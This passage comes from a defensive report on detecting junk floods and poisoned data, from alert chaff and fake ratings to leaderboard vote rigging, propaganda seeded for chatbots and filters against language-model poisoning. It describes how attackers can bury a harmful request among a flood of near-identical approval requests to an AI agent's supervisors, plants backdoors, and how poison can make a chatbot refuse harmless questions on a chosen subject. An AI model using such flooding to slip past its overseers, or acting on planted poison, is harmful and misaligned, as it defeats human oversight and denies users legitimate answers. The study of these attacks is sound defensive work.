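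Grouping alerts risks putting a real one in with the junk. If one real alert resembles the 1,000 junk alerts and the program groups all 1,001 together, the team has 150 items to review, made up of 149 single alerts and the large group. Using its 50 spare reviews to open more alerts from the group gives the team a 5% chance of finding the real one. An attacker who knows how the program groups alerts would therefore flood the team with imitations of the attack he is about to carry out.

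Limiting the rate of alerts has the same weakness. Tedesco and Aickelin tested a token bucket filter, which gains one token a second and holds at most ten. Each alert uses one token, and the system drops any alert that arrives when the bucket is empty. They replayed a recorded flood of 587,482 packets sent in 80 seconds. Without the filter, the detection system produced 300,299 alerts. With the filter applied to the type of alert involved in the flood, it produced 109. The test did not measure how many alerts about real attacks the filter would drop.

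Tedesco and Aickelin prefer to keep one copy of a repeated alert with a count of the repeats, which takes no more space than dropping them. Storing the exact times as well still makes the log about 600 times smaller. Both figures are for identical alerts, and Stick could make the alerts differ by randomising fields such as the addresses. *Strategic Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2008) instead describes a way to protect important alerts, combining the token bucket with a model of how attacks unfold so that the system does not drop an alert that would complete a threatening sequence.

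Modern networks can produce floods of alerts without any chaff. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (2025) cites a dataset with an average of 176 security events per device per day, so a single device could take up most of the example team's time. *AlertBERT* (Karner, Landauer and colleagues, 2026) uses data from simulated attacks on small company networks. One kind of scan raised between 4,500 and 428,000 alerts, while password cracking raised one or two. If the queue included the 428,000 alerts from the largest scan, a team that picked 200 alerts at random would have less than a one in a thousand chance of seeing the password attack.

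A common way to group such alerts is to join any two that arrive within a set time of each other. Karner and colleagues point out that this fails when alerts are dense or when two attacks overlap, because there are no gaps left to separate the groups. Their system trains a small language model on the alerts, which gives each one a vector e that reflects its type, the device it came from and the alerts around it. It then measures the distance between two alerts with times t₁ and t₂ as:

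d = max(|t₁ − t₂|, θ × (1 − cos(e₁, e₂)))

Two alerts are linked only if d is below a threshold, so they have to be close in time and similar in kind. The setting θ determines how much similarity matters. For example, suppose the threshold is 2, θ is 10, and two alerts arrive one second apart with vectors whose cosine is 0.5. Their distance is 5, so they stay separate, whereas a method based on time alone would join them.

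Karner and colleagues report that this consistently beats time-based grouping in tests with up to 12 times the original background noise. However, the added noise was ordinary false alarms from the same simulated networks, whereas an adaptive attacker would design noise to resemble a real attack or confuse the model.

The same arithmetic applies to people who supervise AI agents, because an attacker can swamp them with trivial events or requests for approval. Grouping is more dangerous here, since approving a group lets every action in it go ahead. If an agent asks to send 300 nearly identical emails and one is addressed to an outsider, a program that groups them without comparing recipients will hide the only request that matters. An operator can reduce the flood at its source by limiting an agent's retries, tool calls and parallel tasks, a measure that MITRE added in July 2026. MITRE intends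 the limits to save computing resources, but they also reduce the number of requests an agent generates.

In July 2026 MITRE still rated chaff attacks on AI systems as "Feasible", not as seen in a real incident. There is also little basis for quoting a detection rate, meaning the share of junk that a monitor would catch. Tedesco and Aickelin instead measured how far they could shrink a flood, and Karner and colleagues measured how often pairs of alerts ended up in the right groups.

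### Varied junk, old accounts and slow rates

An attacker can avoid grouping by making every item different. This used to require many human writers or a clever template, but a language model can now write a thousand complaints that share few three-word sequences. The operator can then compare meanings instead of words, using vectors like those in AlertBERT. But honest complaints about the same fault also have similar meanings, so a looser comparison groups more honest users with the junk.

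Limits on each account fail when the attacker has enough accounts. Bursztein notes that widespread rate limiting has encouraged a black market in accounts and network addresses. New accounts are fairly easy to distrust, but a compromised account may have years of normal use behind it. Ramachandran, Feamster and Vempala describe the same problem with spam campaigns, which use many senders so that each sends too little to any single domain to attract attention. In the Gmail example, 20,000 stolen accounts filing five reports each would stay within the cap and still produce 100,000 false reports. To catch this, the operator would have to notice that the same accounts keep voting on the same messages.

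Slowing down helps some attackers more than others. In the security team example, 50 junk alerts a day waste the team's time but hide nothing, because the team can still review everything. At 100 junk alerts a day, 50 alerts go unread. If the team discards them, it misses about six of the 30 real alerts each day. If it keeps them, the backlog reaches 1,000 after 20 days. The backlog behaves like a CUSUM, since each day adds the new alerts and subtracts the 200 the team can review, and it never falls below zero. A team that tracks its backlog will notice a slow flood large enough to hide attacks, even if no single day's count looks unusual.

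False reports have no such minimum, because even a few a day add up in a filter that keeps its old training data.

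## Can fake ratings, votes and machine-written text be detected in bulk?

A fake rating or vote has to favour or harm a particular product or model, unlike a false "not spam" report, which affects a whole filter. The operator can therefore track each item's ratings or votes separately and look for sudden changes. Machine-written text has no such target, so the operator has to look for traces of it in the wording of the whole batch.

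### Fake ratings

A recommender system suggests films or products to users based on the ratings of people with similar tastes. In a shilling attack, fake users give one target item the highest possible rating to promote it (a push attack) or the lowest to demote it (a nuke attack). *Item Anomaly Detection Based on Dynamic Partition for Time Series* (Gao, Tian and colleagues, 2015) cites earlier work in which adding about 1% fake users was enough to put the target at the top of an undefended system's recommendations.

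Fake users also rate other items so that their accounts look normal. They may copy each film's average rating, or give top marks to popular films as many real users do. A detector that looks for odd users has to handle all these disguises. But the attack only works if the fake ratings of the target item are extreme, and attackers usually inject these ratings within a short time because attacks cost money. Gao and colleagues therefore monitor items instead of users.

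Zhang, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2006), in *Attack detection in time series for recommender systems*, had already taken this approach. They put an item's ratings in order of time, divide them into windows of k consecutive ratings, and compute two metrics for each window. One is the average. The other is the entropy, which measures how evenly the ratings are spread:

H = −Σ p_r log₂ p_r

Here p_r is the share of ratings in the window that equal r. The entropy is zero if all ratings are the same and 2.32 if ratings of one to five stars are equally common.

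For example, suppose 10% of a film's ratings are one star, 15% two, 30% three, 30% four and 15% five. The average is 3.25 and the entropy is 2.20. If 25 of the 50 ratings in a window are fake fives, the average rises to 4.13, an increase of 5.3 times the standard deviation between clean windows, and the entropy falls to 1.78. A more careful attacker might give fours, which would raise the average by only 2.3 standard deviations, and a threshold of 3 would miss that. But the entropy would fall further, to 1.59, a drop of about seven standard deviations, because 65% of the ratings in the window would be fours.

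The window size matters because a long window dilutes the attack and a short one is noisy. If m fake fives fall in a window of k ratings, they raise this film's average by 1.75 × m/k. The standard deviation of a clean window's average is 1.18/√k, so the size of the signal is:

z = 1.49 × m/√k

With 25 fake ratings, z is 1.7 in a window of 500, 5.3 in a window of 50 and 7.4 in a window of 25. If the window is shorter than the burst, fake ratings fill it and z is 1.49√k for a window of k ratings, which is only 3.3 for a window of five. The best window is therefore as long as the burst. Zhang and colleagues derive an optimal size for the case where the operator knows the number of fake profiles. In practice the operator doesn't know it, so they also give an algorithm that adjusts the window as it runs. Gao and colleagues object that this algorithm still needs an assumption about what share of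 the ratings the target receives during the attack are fake, which no real operator can know.

Gao and colleagues' alternative is to let the timing of the ratings set the windows. Their program measures the gap between each rating and the next, and divides the history at the long gaps so that a dense burst ends up in an interval of its own. It then compares the mix of ratings in that interval with the mix elsewhere, using a chi-square statistic:

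χ² = Σ (A − E)² / E

A is the number of ratings of each value in each group, and E is the number expected if both groups had the same mix of values. The program flags the interval if χ² exceeds a threshold.

The test used a public collection of 100,000 film ratings from 943 users, leaving out films with fewer than 20 ratings. The table gives the ranges across four kinds of disguise and several amounts of other rating activity by the fake users. The detection rate here is the share of attacks found, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean intervals flagged.

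| Fake users as a share of all users | Detection rate, push attacks | Detection rate, nuke attacks | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70–80% | 83–88% | 5.6–6.1% |
| 3% | 93–95% | 93–98% | 5.7–6.8% |
| 10% | 96–99% | 97–99% | 5.8–8.2% |

The disguise made little difference to the detection rate, as expected, because the method ignores what the fake users do elsewhere. Sparse data had a larger effect, and when the tests included films with few ratings, the method found fewer than 45% of push attacks with five fake ratings.

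The false-alarm rates apply to every interval of every film, so even a low rate can produce many false alarms. If each of the collection's 1,682 films had ten intervals and an attacker had targeted 20 films, a rate of 5.6% would produce about 940 false alarms. Even if the method found all 20 attacks, its precision would be about 2%. Merging more ratings into each interval lowered the false-alarm rate to about 4%, but the detection rate for the smallest push attacks fell below 40%. The method is therefore useful for choosing films to examine, but not for deleting ratings automatically.

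On 618 films with at least 500 ratings each, the newer method detected more than 80% of push attacks with over 200 fake ratings. The older fixed-window method, from *Detection of Abnormal Item Based on Time Intervals for Recommender Systems* (Gao, Yuan and colleagues, 2014), detected fewer than 60%.

The researchers injected all these attacks as bursts. An attacker who adds one rating a week leaves no dense interval to find, and a film that wins a prize may receive a burst of genuine five-star ratings. *Temporal Opinion Spam Detection by Multivariate Indicative Signals* describes a way to tell fake bursts of reviews from genuine ones. The method tracks several signals for each product, looks for a sudden change in one of them, and uses the others to help an analyst work out what happened. For example, a burst from new accounts might suggest a campaign, while a burst from established reviewers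 might suggest a real event such as a prize.

*Is There A Bottom Line for Poisoning* studies fake ratings designed to be hard to find, and reports a detection rate 12.34% higher on average than existing methods, with 2.75% fewer false alarms. Its method also found extreme ratings and contradictory review styles in real data. Those data had no labels identifying fake users, so they can't be used to measure the detection rate for real attacks.

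### Votes on a model leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, ranks language models by public vote. A user types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site then reveals the names and adds the vote to its rankings. It gives each model i a rating Q_i under the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that i beats j is:

Pr(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Q_i − Q_j)/s))

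Hiding models' names on a voting-based leaderboard is supposed to stop people from voting for a favourite, but *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang et al., 2025) found that an attacker can usually work out which model wrote an answer. Asking "Who are you?" identified the model's family more than 90% of the time, although the leaderboard discards votes from conversations that mention a model's name. The attacker can avoid that filter by collecting 50 answers per model to an ordinary prompt and training a simple classifier on the words in them. With well-chosen prompts, such classifiers recognised most models with over 95% accuracy.

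The attacker then submits prompts and votes only when the target appears. Huang and colleagues simulated this on 1.67 million real votes, assuming 95% accuracy:

| Change in the target's rank | False votes | Prompts submitted |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The 696 votes that moved a model from second to first were 0.04% of all votes, so monitoring total volume would not detect them. They were about 3.5% of that model's 20,071 votes. Low-ranked models were easier to move because they had received fewer votes.

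The attacker needs about 65 prompts for every vote. This is roughly the number expected from random pairing, since two models drawn from about 130 will include the target about once in 65 draws. The many conversations the attacker abandons may be easier to notice than the votes.

Huang and colleagues also propose a statistical test for accounts that vote strangely. The operator first estimates from past votes how likely an honest user is to make each choice. For an account with votes x₁ to x_n, the operator multiplies these probabilities to get a likelihood L and computes:

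T = −2 ln L

A high T means the account made choices that honest users rarely make. The operator then simulates many honest users with the same number of votes and flags the account if fewer than 1% of them have a T at least as high.

For example, suppose an account votes four times in pairs where honest users choose model A 30% of the time, and it chooses A every time. L is 0.3⁴, or 0.0081, and T is 9.6. About 0.8% of simulated honest users would do the same, so the operator flags the account. If the account had stopped after three votes, the figure would have been 2.7% and the account would have passed.

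The average user in the data cast only 3.5 votes, so an attacker could spread 696 votes over 232 accounts, three each, and no account would stand out by its vote count. But each account would submit about 194 prompts to cast its three votes, which an operator who counts prompts would notice.

The formula also implies that an attacker is less likely to be detected when promoting a popular model. If honest users choose A 70% of the time, an account that always chooses A has the lowest possible T. The account's votes on other pairs can still expose the attacker. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the test could identify attackers who voted at random on pairs without the target model, but those who followed the public ranking on these pairs easily avoided detection.

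The researchers propose that the operator publish a slightly false ranking by adding random noise to the ratings. An attacker who copies the published order then makes different choices from honest users. More noise makes attackers easier to detect, but it also puts more models in the wrong place, which is a serious drawback for a site whose purpose is to rank them.

It may work better to make the attack expensive. Huang and colleagues calculate its cost as:

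cost = ⌈N/m⌉ × c_account + N × c_action + c_detector

N is the number of actions, m is the number allowed per account, and the three c terms are the costs of an account, an action and the classifier. The brackets round the number of accounts up. Without defences, the attacker needs one account and pays almost nothing per action, so the cost is essentially the $440 for training the classifier on 200 prompts. With a limit of ten prompts per account, moving a model from second to first would take 4,500 accounts. If the site ignored votes on prompts already used, the attacker would need a new classifier for each prompt, at about $2.20 each, and the same move would cost about $99,000.

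That last defence fails if the attacker can recognise the target without a classifier. A model's owner, for instance, can log its answers or put a hidden watermark in them, and also has the most to gain. An attacker with enough money could also hire many people to vote by hand, which Huang and colleagues concede nobody could reliably prevent.

All of this was done in simulation. Chatbot Arena told the researchers that it knew of no attempts to manipulate its rankings and was adding logins and more bot checks to its existing defences. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) nevertheless finds that rankings built on LMArena data remain open to manipulation through strategic voting (the attack above), strategic nomination (choosing which models to enter) and strategic prompting (choosing the questions). A developer who enters extra models to change the order needs no dishonest voters, so a test for strange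 accounts would not detect this. The paper used less data than the full leaderboard and mostly assumed that attackers can identify the models, so it doesn't establish how well these methods would work on the live site.

### Estimating the machine-written share of a corpus

Language models can now write reviews, comments and web pages in any quantity. People do barely better than chance at telling machine-written text from human writing, according to studies cited in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024). Automatic detectors are also unreliable on single documents, and OpenAI withdrew its own in 2023 because of its low accuracy. Liang and colleagues therefore estimate what share of a whole collection is machine-written, without judging individual documents.

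They studied peer reviews, the reports in which researchers assess papers submitted to a conference. They collected reviews written before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and had a language model write reviews under the same instructions. They then counted how many sentences in each set contained each adjective. Some adjectives are much more common in the machine-written reviews. One of them, "commendable", became 9.8 times as likely to appear in a sentence of a review for ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, after ChatGPT's release.

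If a share a of the sentences in a new collection is machine-written, the probability of seeing a sentence x is:

(1 − a) × P(x) + a × Q(x)

P(x) is the probability of sentence x in human text, and Q(x) is its probability in machine text. The program calculates each by multiplying, for every adjective on its list, the probability that the adjective is present if the sentence contains it, or absent if it doesn't. It then adds up the logarithms of the mixture over all sentences and chooses the a that gives the highest total.

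An invented example with two words shows how this works. Suppose "commendable" appears in 1% of human sentences and 11% of machine sentences, while "unclear" appears in 5% of human sentences and 1% of machine sentences. A new collection of 10,000 sentences has 194 with only "commendable", 454 with only "unclear", six with both and 9,346 with neither. For a sentence with only "commendable", P is 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095 and Q is 0.11 × 0.99 = 0.1089. If a is 10%, its probability is 0.9 × 0.0095 + 0.1 × 0.1089 = 0.0194, which predicts the 194 such sentences in the collection. The totals for five values of a are:

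| Machine-written share a | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| 0% | −2,886.9 |
| 5% | −2,853.5 |
| 10% | −2,845.4 |
| 15% | −2,851.4 |
| 20% | −2,866.7 |

The best estimate is 10%. The example is built so that each word gives this estimate on its own. "Commendable", for instance, appears in 2% of the sentences, which is 90% of 1% plus 10% of 11%. In real text, different words give different estimates, and the likelihood gives more weight to the words that carry more information.

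Liang and colleagues tested the method on mixtures of human and machine-written reviews in known proportions. Its estimates of the machine-written share were within 1.8 percentage points of the truth for ICLR and for another large conference, NeurIPS, and within 2.4 points for CoRL, a robotics conference. The best detector that judges each text separately was off by up to 6.2 points on ICLR reviews and 11.2 points on reviews from other conferences.

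On real reviews, the estimated share rose from 1.6% before ChatGPT's release to 10.6% after it at ICLR, from 1.9% to 9.1% at NeurIPS, and from 2.4% to 6.5% at CoRL. It was 16.9% at EMNLP, a language-processing conference for which the study had no earlier data. The share did not rise significantly at journals in the Nature group. The small pre-release values are probably errors, since almost nobody could have been using such a tool then, and they are consistent with the errors found in validation.

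An operator could run the same calculation on every batch and track the share as another quality metric. A jump of nine points would be obvious, but a flood that made up 1% of the text would be within the method's error, as would the 0.1% that may be enough for a backdoor.

The estimate also doesn't identify which sentences are machine-written. In the example, 1,000 of the 10,000 sentences are machine-written, but only 110 of those contain "commendable", as do 90 human-written sentences. An operator who deleted every sentence with that word would have a detection rate of 11% (110 of 1,000) and a precision of 55% (110 of 200). The estimated share can still be accurate, because errors on individual sentences largely average out over thousands of them.

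A high share of machine-written text does not prove malice. When Liang and colleagues reduced human reviews to outlines and had a language model expand them again, their method counted the results as machine-written. When the model only corrected typing errors and grammar, the estimate barely rose. The share was also higher among reviews submitted within three days of the deadline, which suggests busy reviewers more than an organised attack. A spam campaign written by people would not raise the share. Machine text that appears harmless can also carry hidden traits from the model that wrote it.

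Newer models can make the estimate too low. If 10% of the collection were machine-written by a model that used "commendable" in 3% of its sentences instead of 11%, the word would appear in 1.2% of the collection's sentences. An operator with the old reference text would then infer from that word a machine-written share of 2%. People who edit out the typical adjectives also lower the estimate. The estimate can also be too high if people pick up the word themselves. If they used it in 2% of their own sentences, the estimate from that word would be 10% even with no machine text.

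Liang and colleagues found that a version trained only on text from GPT-3.5 also worked on text from its successor, GPT-4, so the method can still work after some change of model. They still advise choosing the model most similar to the one people are likely to be using. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) repeats the range of 6.5% to 16.9% for the same four conferences. The validation figures are for 2023 models, so an operator in 2026 would need to generate new reference text and measure the error again.

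### The Pravda network

Programs collect web pages as training data, and some chatbots search the web when they answer. The Pravda network, which is unrelated to the newspaper, publishes pro-Russian propaganda on about 150 sites. It published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), or about 66 per site per day. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) explains that the network collects this material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers rather than writing its own. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, says a company in Russian-occupied Crimea runs the network, according to Militarnyi's *Russia ‘Infected’ Chatbots with Propaganda*.

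In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, warned that the network seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at human readers, and called this "LLM grooming". *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, written by the people who coined the term and published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, refers only to a "potential intent" to make chatbots repeat propaganda. This caution is reasonable because they infer the intent from how the network behaves.

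NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published an audit of ten leading chatbots on March 6, 2025. The chatbots repeated false claims spread by a Russian fake news network in 33.55% of their responses and gave no answer in 18.22%. They identified the claims as disinformation in the other 48.2%, though The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* notes that they sometimes cited the misleading sites while doing so.

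Another audit tested ten chatbots on 19 false claims from a different Russian network, a group of 167 sites run by John Mark Dougan. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *AI chatbots spread Russian propaganda*, the chatbots repeated the false claim in 181 of 570 answers (31.75%), 152 times as fact and 29 times with a warning. They debunked the claim in 245 answers and refused to answer in 144 cases.

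The two results are close, but the audits used different claims, so they don't show whether the problem grew or shrank. The auditors also chose questions about claims they already knew to be false, so the one-third rate doesn't apply to chatbot answers in general. The Pravda network copies its material, so a chatbot that repeats one of its claims may have found it in the original source.

Sources also disagree about how the claims reach the chatbots. The articles may enter the training data, so that the model learns the claims. Meduza's headline refers to training data, and the *Bulletin* article describes an "internal corruption" of the models. Alternatively, the chatbot may find the articles through live search, in which it fetches web pages after the user asks a question and summarises them. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western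 Artificial Intelligence Tools*, the report on NewsGuard's own audit, write that the network infiltrates the chatbots' "retrieved data", which fits live search better.

The citations also suggest that the false answers come from live search, because a chatbot that links to one of the network's pages has most likely just retrieved it. ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, reports that the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab also found popular chatbots citing the network's domains. This evidence doesn't rule out an effect through training, because a model can learn a claim without being able to cite its source. Asking the same questions with search on and off would help separate the two effects. If the false answers disappeared when search was off, training could not be the main cause.

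If the claims come in through training, the developer can look for near-copies and for sudden growth in the number of pages from a group of related sites. Copied material should be fairly easy to match, although even 3.6 million articles may be a small share of the web. If the claims come in through search, checks on the training data won't catch them, and the developer has to judge the pages that the chatbot retrieves for each question. The network's share of the whole web then hardly matters, because when no reliable outlet has refuted an obscure false claim, most of the pages that a search returns may come from the network. Blocking its 150 domains would help in both cases, but the same claims would still be available from the state media that it copies.

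## How much poison do filters on individual records catch?

A batch metric can show that something is wrong, but an operator still needs a filter on individual records to find the bad ones. In published tests, such filters have caught anywhere from none to all of the poison. The result depends more on how odd the poison looks, which the attacker controls, than on how much of it there is.

### What the filters measure

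The simplest filter measures how far a record lies from data the operator knows is clean. Esfandiari and colleagues describe a version for labelled data. It treats each record as a point, averages the points that share a label, and scores a new record by its distance from the average for its label. A message labelled "safe" gets a high score if it lies far from the average safe message. A clean message on an unusual subject also gets a high score, and a poisoned message in everyday wording gets a low one.

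Another filter compares a record's label with the labels of its nearest neighbours. If nine of the ten messages most similar to a new one are labelled "phishing" and the new one is labelled "safe", the filter flags it. This works against false labels scattered through the data, but an attacker can defeat it by submitting a group of similar messages with the same false label. If the filter takes a majority vote of ten neighbours, seven near-copies are enough, because each copy then has the other six among its neighbours. The filter also misses poisoned records whose labels are correct.

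Two methods look at a trained model's internal representations, the lists of numbers into which a neural network converts its inputs before it classifies them. A model with a backdoor may recognise most airliners by their shape and the poisoned ones by a magenta square, so the two kinds of "airliner" have different representations. Activation clustering takes all training records with one label and divides their representations into two groups. If one group is small and clearly separate, the operator inspects it. The spectral signatures method finds the direction v in which the representations of one label vary most. It then scores each record i by how far its representation r_i lies from the mean r̄ in that direction:

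s_i = ((r_i − r̄) · v)²

Both methods need enough poison to form a visible group. Suppose the clean representations have the same variance σ² in every direction and the poisoned ones lie 6σ away. If a share q of the records with that label is poisoned, the poison adds q(1 − q) × 36σ² to the variance along the line between the groups. At 5%, it adds 1.7σ², and the direction stands out. At 0.1%, it adds only 0.04σ², which chance variation can hide, so the method may pick a direction unrelated to the poison.

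Web text has no labels, so developers score the writing itself. A quality classifier rates each document as good or poor text. A perplexity filter measures how surprising a document is to a language model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln p_i)

Here n is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) and p_i is the probability that the model assigned to the i-th token, given the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1/10, the perplexity would be 10. A related filter uses the training loss, which for text is the logarithm of the perplexity, and drops the examples that the model predicts worst.

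An operator can also have a language model judge each record against written criteria. The model could in principle detect that a fluent, correct record serves a suspicious purpose, but it would have to infer that purpose from that record alone.

### Filtering files for a malware detector

Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026), in *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, measured how much damage poison does and how well a filter works against it. They simulated a security company that retrains its malware detector on files from outside. Their Windows programs were half malicious and half benign. They used 40% to train the original detector, 20% as the incoming feed, 20% to train the filter and 20% to test the results.

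The attacker adds pieces of benign programs to a malicious program without changing what the malicious program does. Some additions go into the import address table, which lists the functions that a program borrows from other files. Others are whole sections of code or data. The attacker searches by trial and error for additions that make their own detector classify the file as benign. They train that detector on public data and cannot see the company's data or models, but they and the company measure similar features of each file.

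The researchers then assumed that the company's labelling process also failed, so the modified malware entered the training data labelled "benign". In the table, recall is the share of malicious files that the retrained detector flags as malicious, and the false-alarm rate is the share of benign files it flags as malicious.

| Additions to each poisoned file | Poison share | Recall | False-alarm rate | ROC AUC | Decision threshold |
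|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 0% | 94.7% | 3.2% | 0.992 | 0.60 |
| 2 import entries | 2.85% | 86.0% | 0.9% | 0.992 | 0.79 |
| 2 sections | 5.81% | 93.4% | 2.1% | 0.993 | 0.67 |
| 2 import entries, 2 sections | 5.24% | 93.5% | 2.1% | 0.993 | 0.68 |
| 5 import entries, 5 sections | 6.68% | 93.0% | 1.9% | 0.992 | 0.70 |
| 8 import entries, 8 sections | 6.73% | 93.1% | 2.0% | 0.992 | 0.70 |

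The lightest modification did by far the most damage, even though it used the smallest share of poison. The original detector missed 53 of every 1,000 malicious files, while the poisoned one missed 140.

The poisoned detector still ranked files almost as well as before. Its ROC AUC, the probability that it scores a random malicious file higher than a random benign one, hardly changed. The main change was to the threshold above which a score counts as malicious, which rose from 0.60 to 0.79. Fewer files of either kind exceeded it, so false alarms also fell, from 32 to 9 per 1,000 benign files.

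The paper does not explain the rise, but mislabeled malware is a likely cause. The company sets its threshold to keep false alarms low. Malware labeled "benign" often gets a high score, so it looks like a false alarm and pushes the threshold up. If this is right, an operator with a trusted test set could recover much of the lost recall by resetting the threshold, without identifying any poisoned files.

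Dolejš and colleagues suggest that lightly modified files do more damage because they lie closer to the detector's decision boundary. Adding two import entries changed the verdict of the attacker's own detector on only 2.9% of the malicious files, compared with 50.8% for the heaviest additions, so the lightly modified files were close to ordinary malware with false labels. The detector's performance stayed stable when the researchers labeled the modified files correctly, so the false labels caused the damage.

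The filter consists of three models. One uses the distribution of bytes in a file, another its content (such as text strings and library names), and the third its structure. A file enters the training data only if all three models agree on it, and the rest can go to an analyst. Against the heaviest modification, the byte model caught 25.0% of poisoned files, the content model 18.4% and the structure model 94.2%. Together they caught 95.6%, only 1.4 percentage points more than the structure model alone.

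The filter kept 84.5% of the clean data and set aside the other 15.5%. In a feed of 10,000 files with 100 poisoned ones, a filter with these rates would send the analyst about 96 poisoned files and 1,535 clean ones, so only 6% of the files sent would be poisoned (the filter's precision). That is a heavy load for analysts at a company with a large feed. Dolejš and colleagues cite an estimate of 560,000 new malware samples a day worldwide.

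The 95.6% also applies to poison that barely hurt the detector. The paper gives no such percentage for the files with two import entries, which hurt it much more. It does describe changes to the import table as highly detectable by the structure model, so the filter may work well on those files too.

In the experiment, the attacker poisoned the feed once and the company retrained once, on a reduced set of 12,500 files. In a real pipeline, the poison that gets through each day can accumulate. The filter also learned from a fifth of the data, which the attacker never touched. A company that updates its filter from the same feed as its detector would lose that protection.

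### Poison that looks like ordinary examples

Poison for a language model can be an ordinary question and answer, unlike malware with foreign sections in it, which has an unusual structure. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) studies companies that fine-tune a model on conversations contributed by users. An attacker who wants the finished model to reveal other users' questions submits a normal mathematics question and answer, along with an exchange that asks for a question on some topic, such as matrices, and gives that question as the response. The model learns to answer such requests with questions from its training data. In one setting, 50 poisoned examples let the attacker recover 8.8% of other users' questions almost word for word, up from 2.4%.

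The researchers then mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 benign ones and tried three text anomaly detectors (CVDD, DATE and SIK) and a language-model judge. After removing duplicates, they set each anomaly detector to flag the strangest 2% of the examples. The table gives the F1 score, which combines precision P and detection rate R as 2PR/(P + R) and equals 1 for a perfect filter.

| Filter | Instruction only | Response only | Both |
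|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD | 0 | 0.378 | 0.139 |
| DATE | 0.038 | 0 | 0 |
| SIK | 0 | 0.020 | 0 |
| Language-model judge | not tested | not tested | 0.024 |

Five of the ten configurations found no poison, by Furukawa and Oprea's own figures, though they write that most did not find any. The best one had a detection rate of 38.8% and a precision of 36.9%, consistent with flagging about 38 poisoned responses and 65 clean ones. That is far better than chance, since flagging 2% of the responses at random would find about 2% of the poison. But the researchers set the threshold to match the amount of poison, which a real operator would not know.

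The judge rated each example on its relevance to the task, its safety, its respect for privacy and similar criteria. It found 4.1% of the poison with a precision of 1.7%. These figures imply that it flagged about 4.6% of the clean examples, so it did no better than chance. This is unsurprising, because a request for a mathematics question followed by a mathematics question meets all of those criteria.

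On instructions, DATE had a detection rate of 40% but a precision of only 2%. It flagged about 100 instructions, so these rates imply that it caught roughly two of five distinct poisoned instructions. If so, the 100 poisoned examples shared about five instructions, and removing duplicates discarded the clearest evidence of the attack. Counting repeated instructions takes less computation than running the detectors and might have worked better than any of them, at least until the attacker began to reword the instructions.

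*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2025) studies poison that teaches a chatbot to refuse harmless questions about a chosen subject, such as one political party. Each poisoned example pairs such a question with a polite refusal. To test a filter, the researchers fine-tuned a Llama model on 10,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, and removed the half with the highest training loss, on the theory that a model learns clean examples sooner than poisoned ones. This removed 48% of the poison, while deleting half the data at random would have removed about 50%. Poison made up 1.04% of the remaining examples, up from 1%.

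The researchers suggest that the filter failed because the model had already learned to refuse harmful requests in its earlier training, so the loss on a few more refusals was not particularly high.

Al Mamun and colleagues also tested a detector that examines a model's internal activations while it processes a prompt. The detector screens prompts instead of training records, but like activation clustering, it relies on poisoned behaviour producing distinct activations. Its accuracy was 98–100% on two known backdoors with fixed trigger phrases, but 5–13% on the refusal attack. Half the test prompts were clean, so labelling everything clean would have scored 50%, and the 5–13% is probably the share of poisoned prompts that the detector caught. The detector was trained on refusals about one subject and did not reliably detect refusals about another.

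Filters did much better against the poison in *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025), which was designed to let a dataset's owner find out whether somebody had trained a language model on it. The owner chooses a secret prompt and response but puts neither in the data, so an operator who searched the data for the prompt would find nothing. Instead, a program searches for other texts to include that change the model's weights in nearly the same direction as training on the secret would. The method worked on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters with less than 0.005% of the training tokens poisoned.

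The poisoned texts are easy to recognise because they read like strings of unrelated words. An off-the-shelf quality classifier rated every one of them as low quality. Bouaziz and colleagues also measured their perplexity with a Llama model, at 8.6 on average, and conclude that either filter could remove them. The evidence for the quality classifier is stronger, because the paper gives no perplexity for clean text, which is needed to set a threshold. The paper also does not report how much clean text either filter would discard. The classifier's perfect detection rate applies to attackers who, like the researchers, make no attempt to hide the poison.

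### A test with a mathematical guarantee

A detection rate measured on one attack may not hold for the next, so Esfandiari and colleagues looked for a test that comes with a proof. The operator needs a dataset known to be clean and a second one that may contain poison, and trains a model on each. For an image x and a possible label y, a score measures how strange the pair looks to the model. The p-value compares this score with those of n known examples:

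p(y) = (number of examples at least as strange as (x, y), counting the new pair itself) / (n + 1)

Each model's prediction set contains every label whose p-value exceeds a threshold ε. The test flags the image if the two sets have no label in common.

For example, if ε is 0.05, the clean model might give the military jet with the magenta square a p-value of 0.60 for "military jet" and 0.02 for "airliner", so its set contains only "military jet". The poisoned model might give p-values of 0.01 and 0.90, so its set contains only "airliner". The sets do not overlap, so the test flags the image. For a jet without the square, both sets would contain "military jet" and the image would pass.

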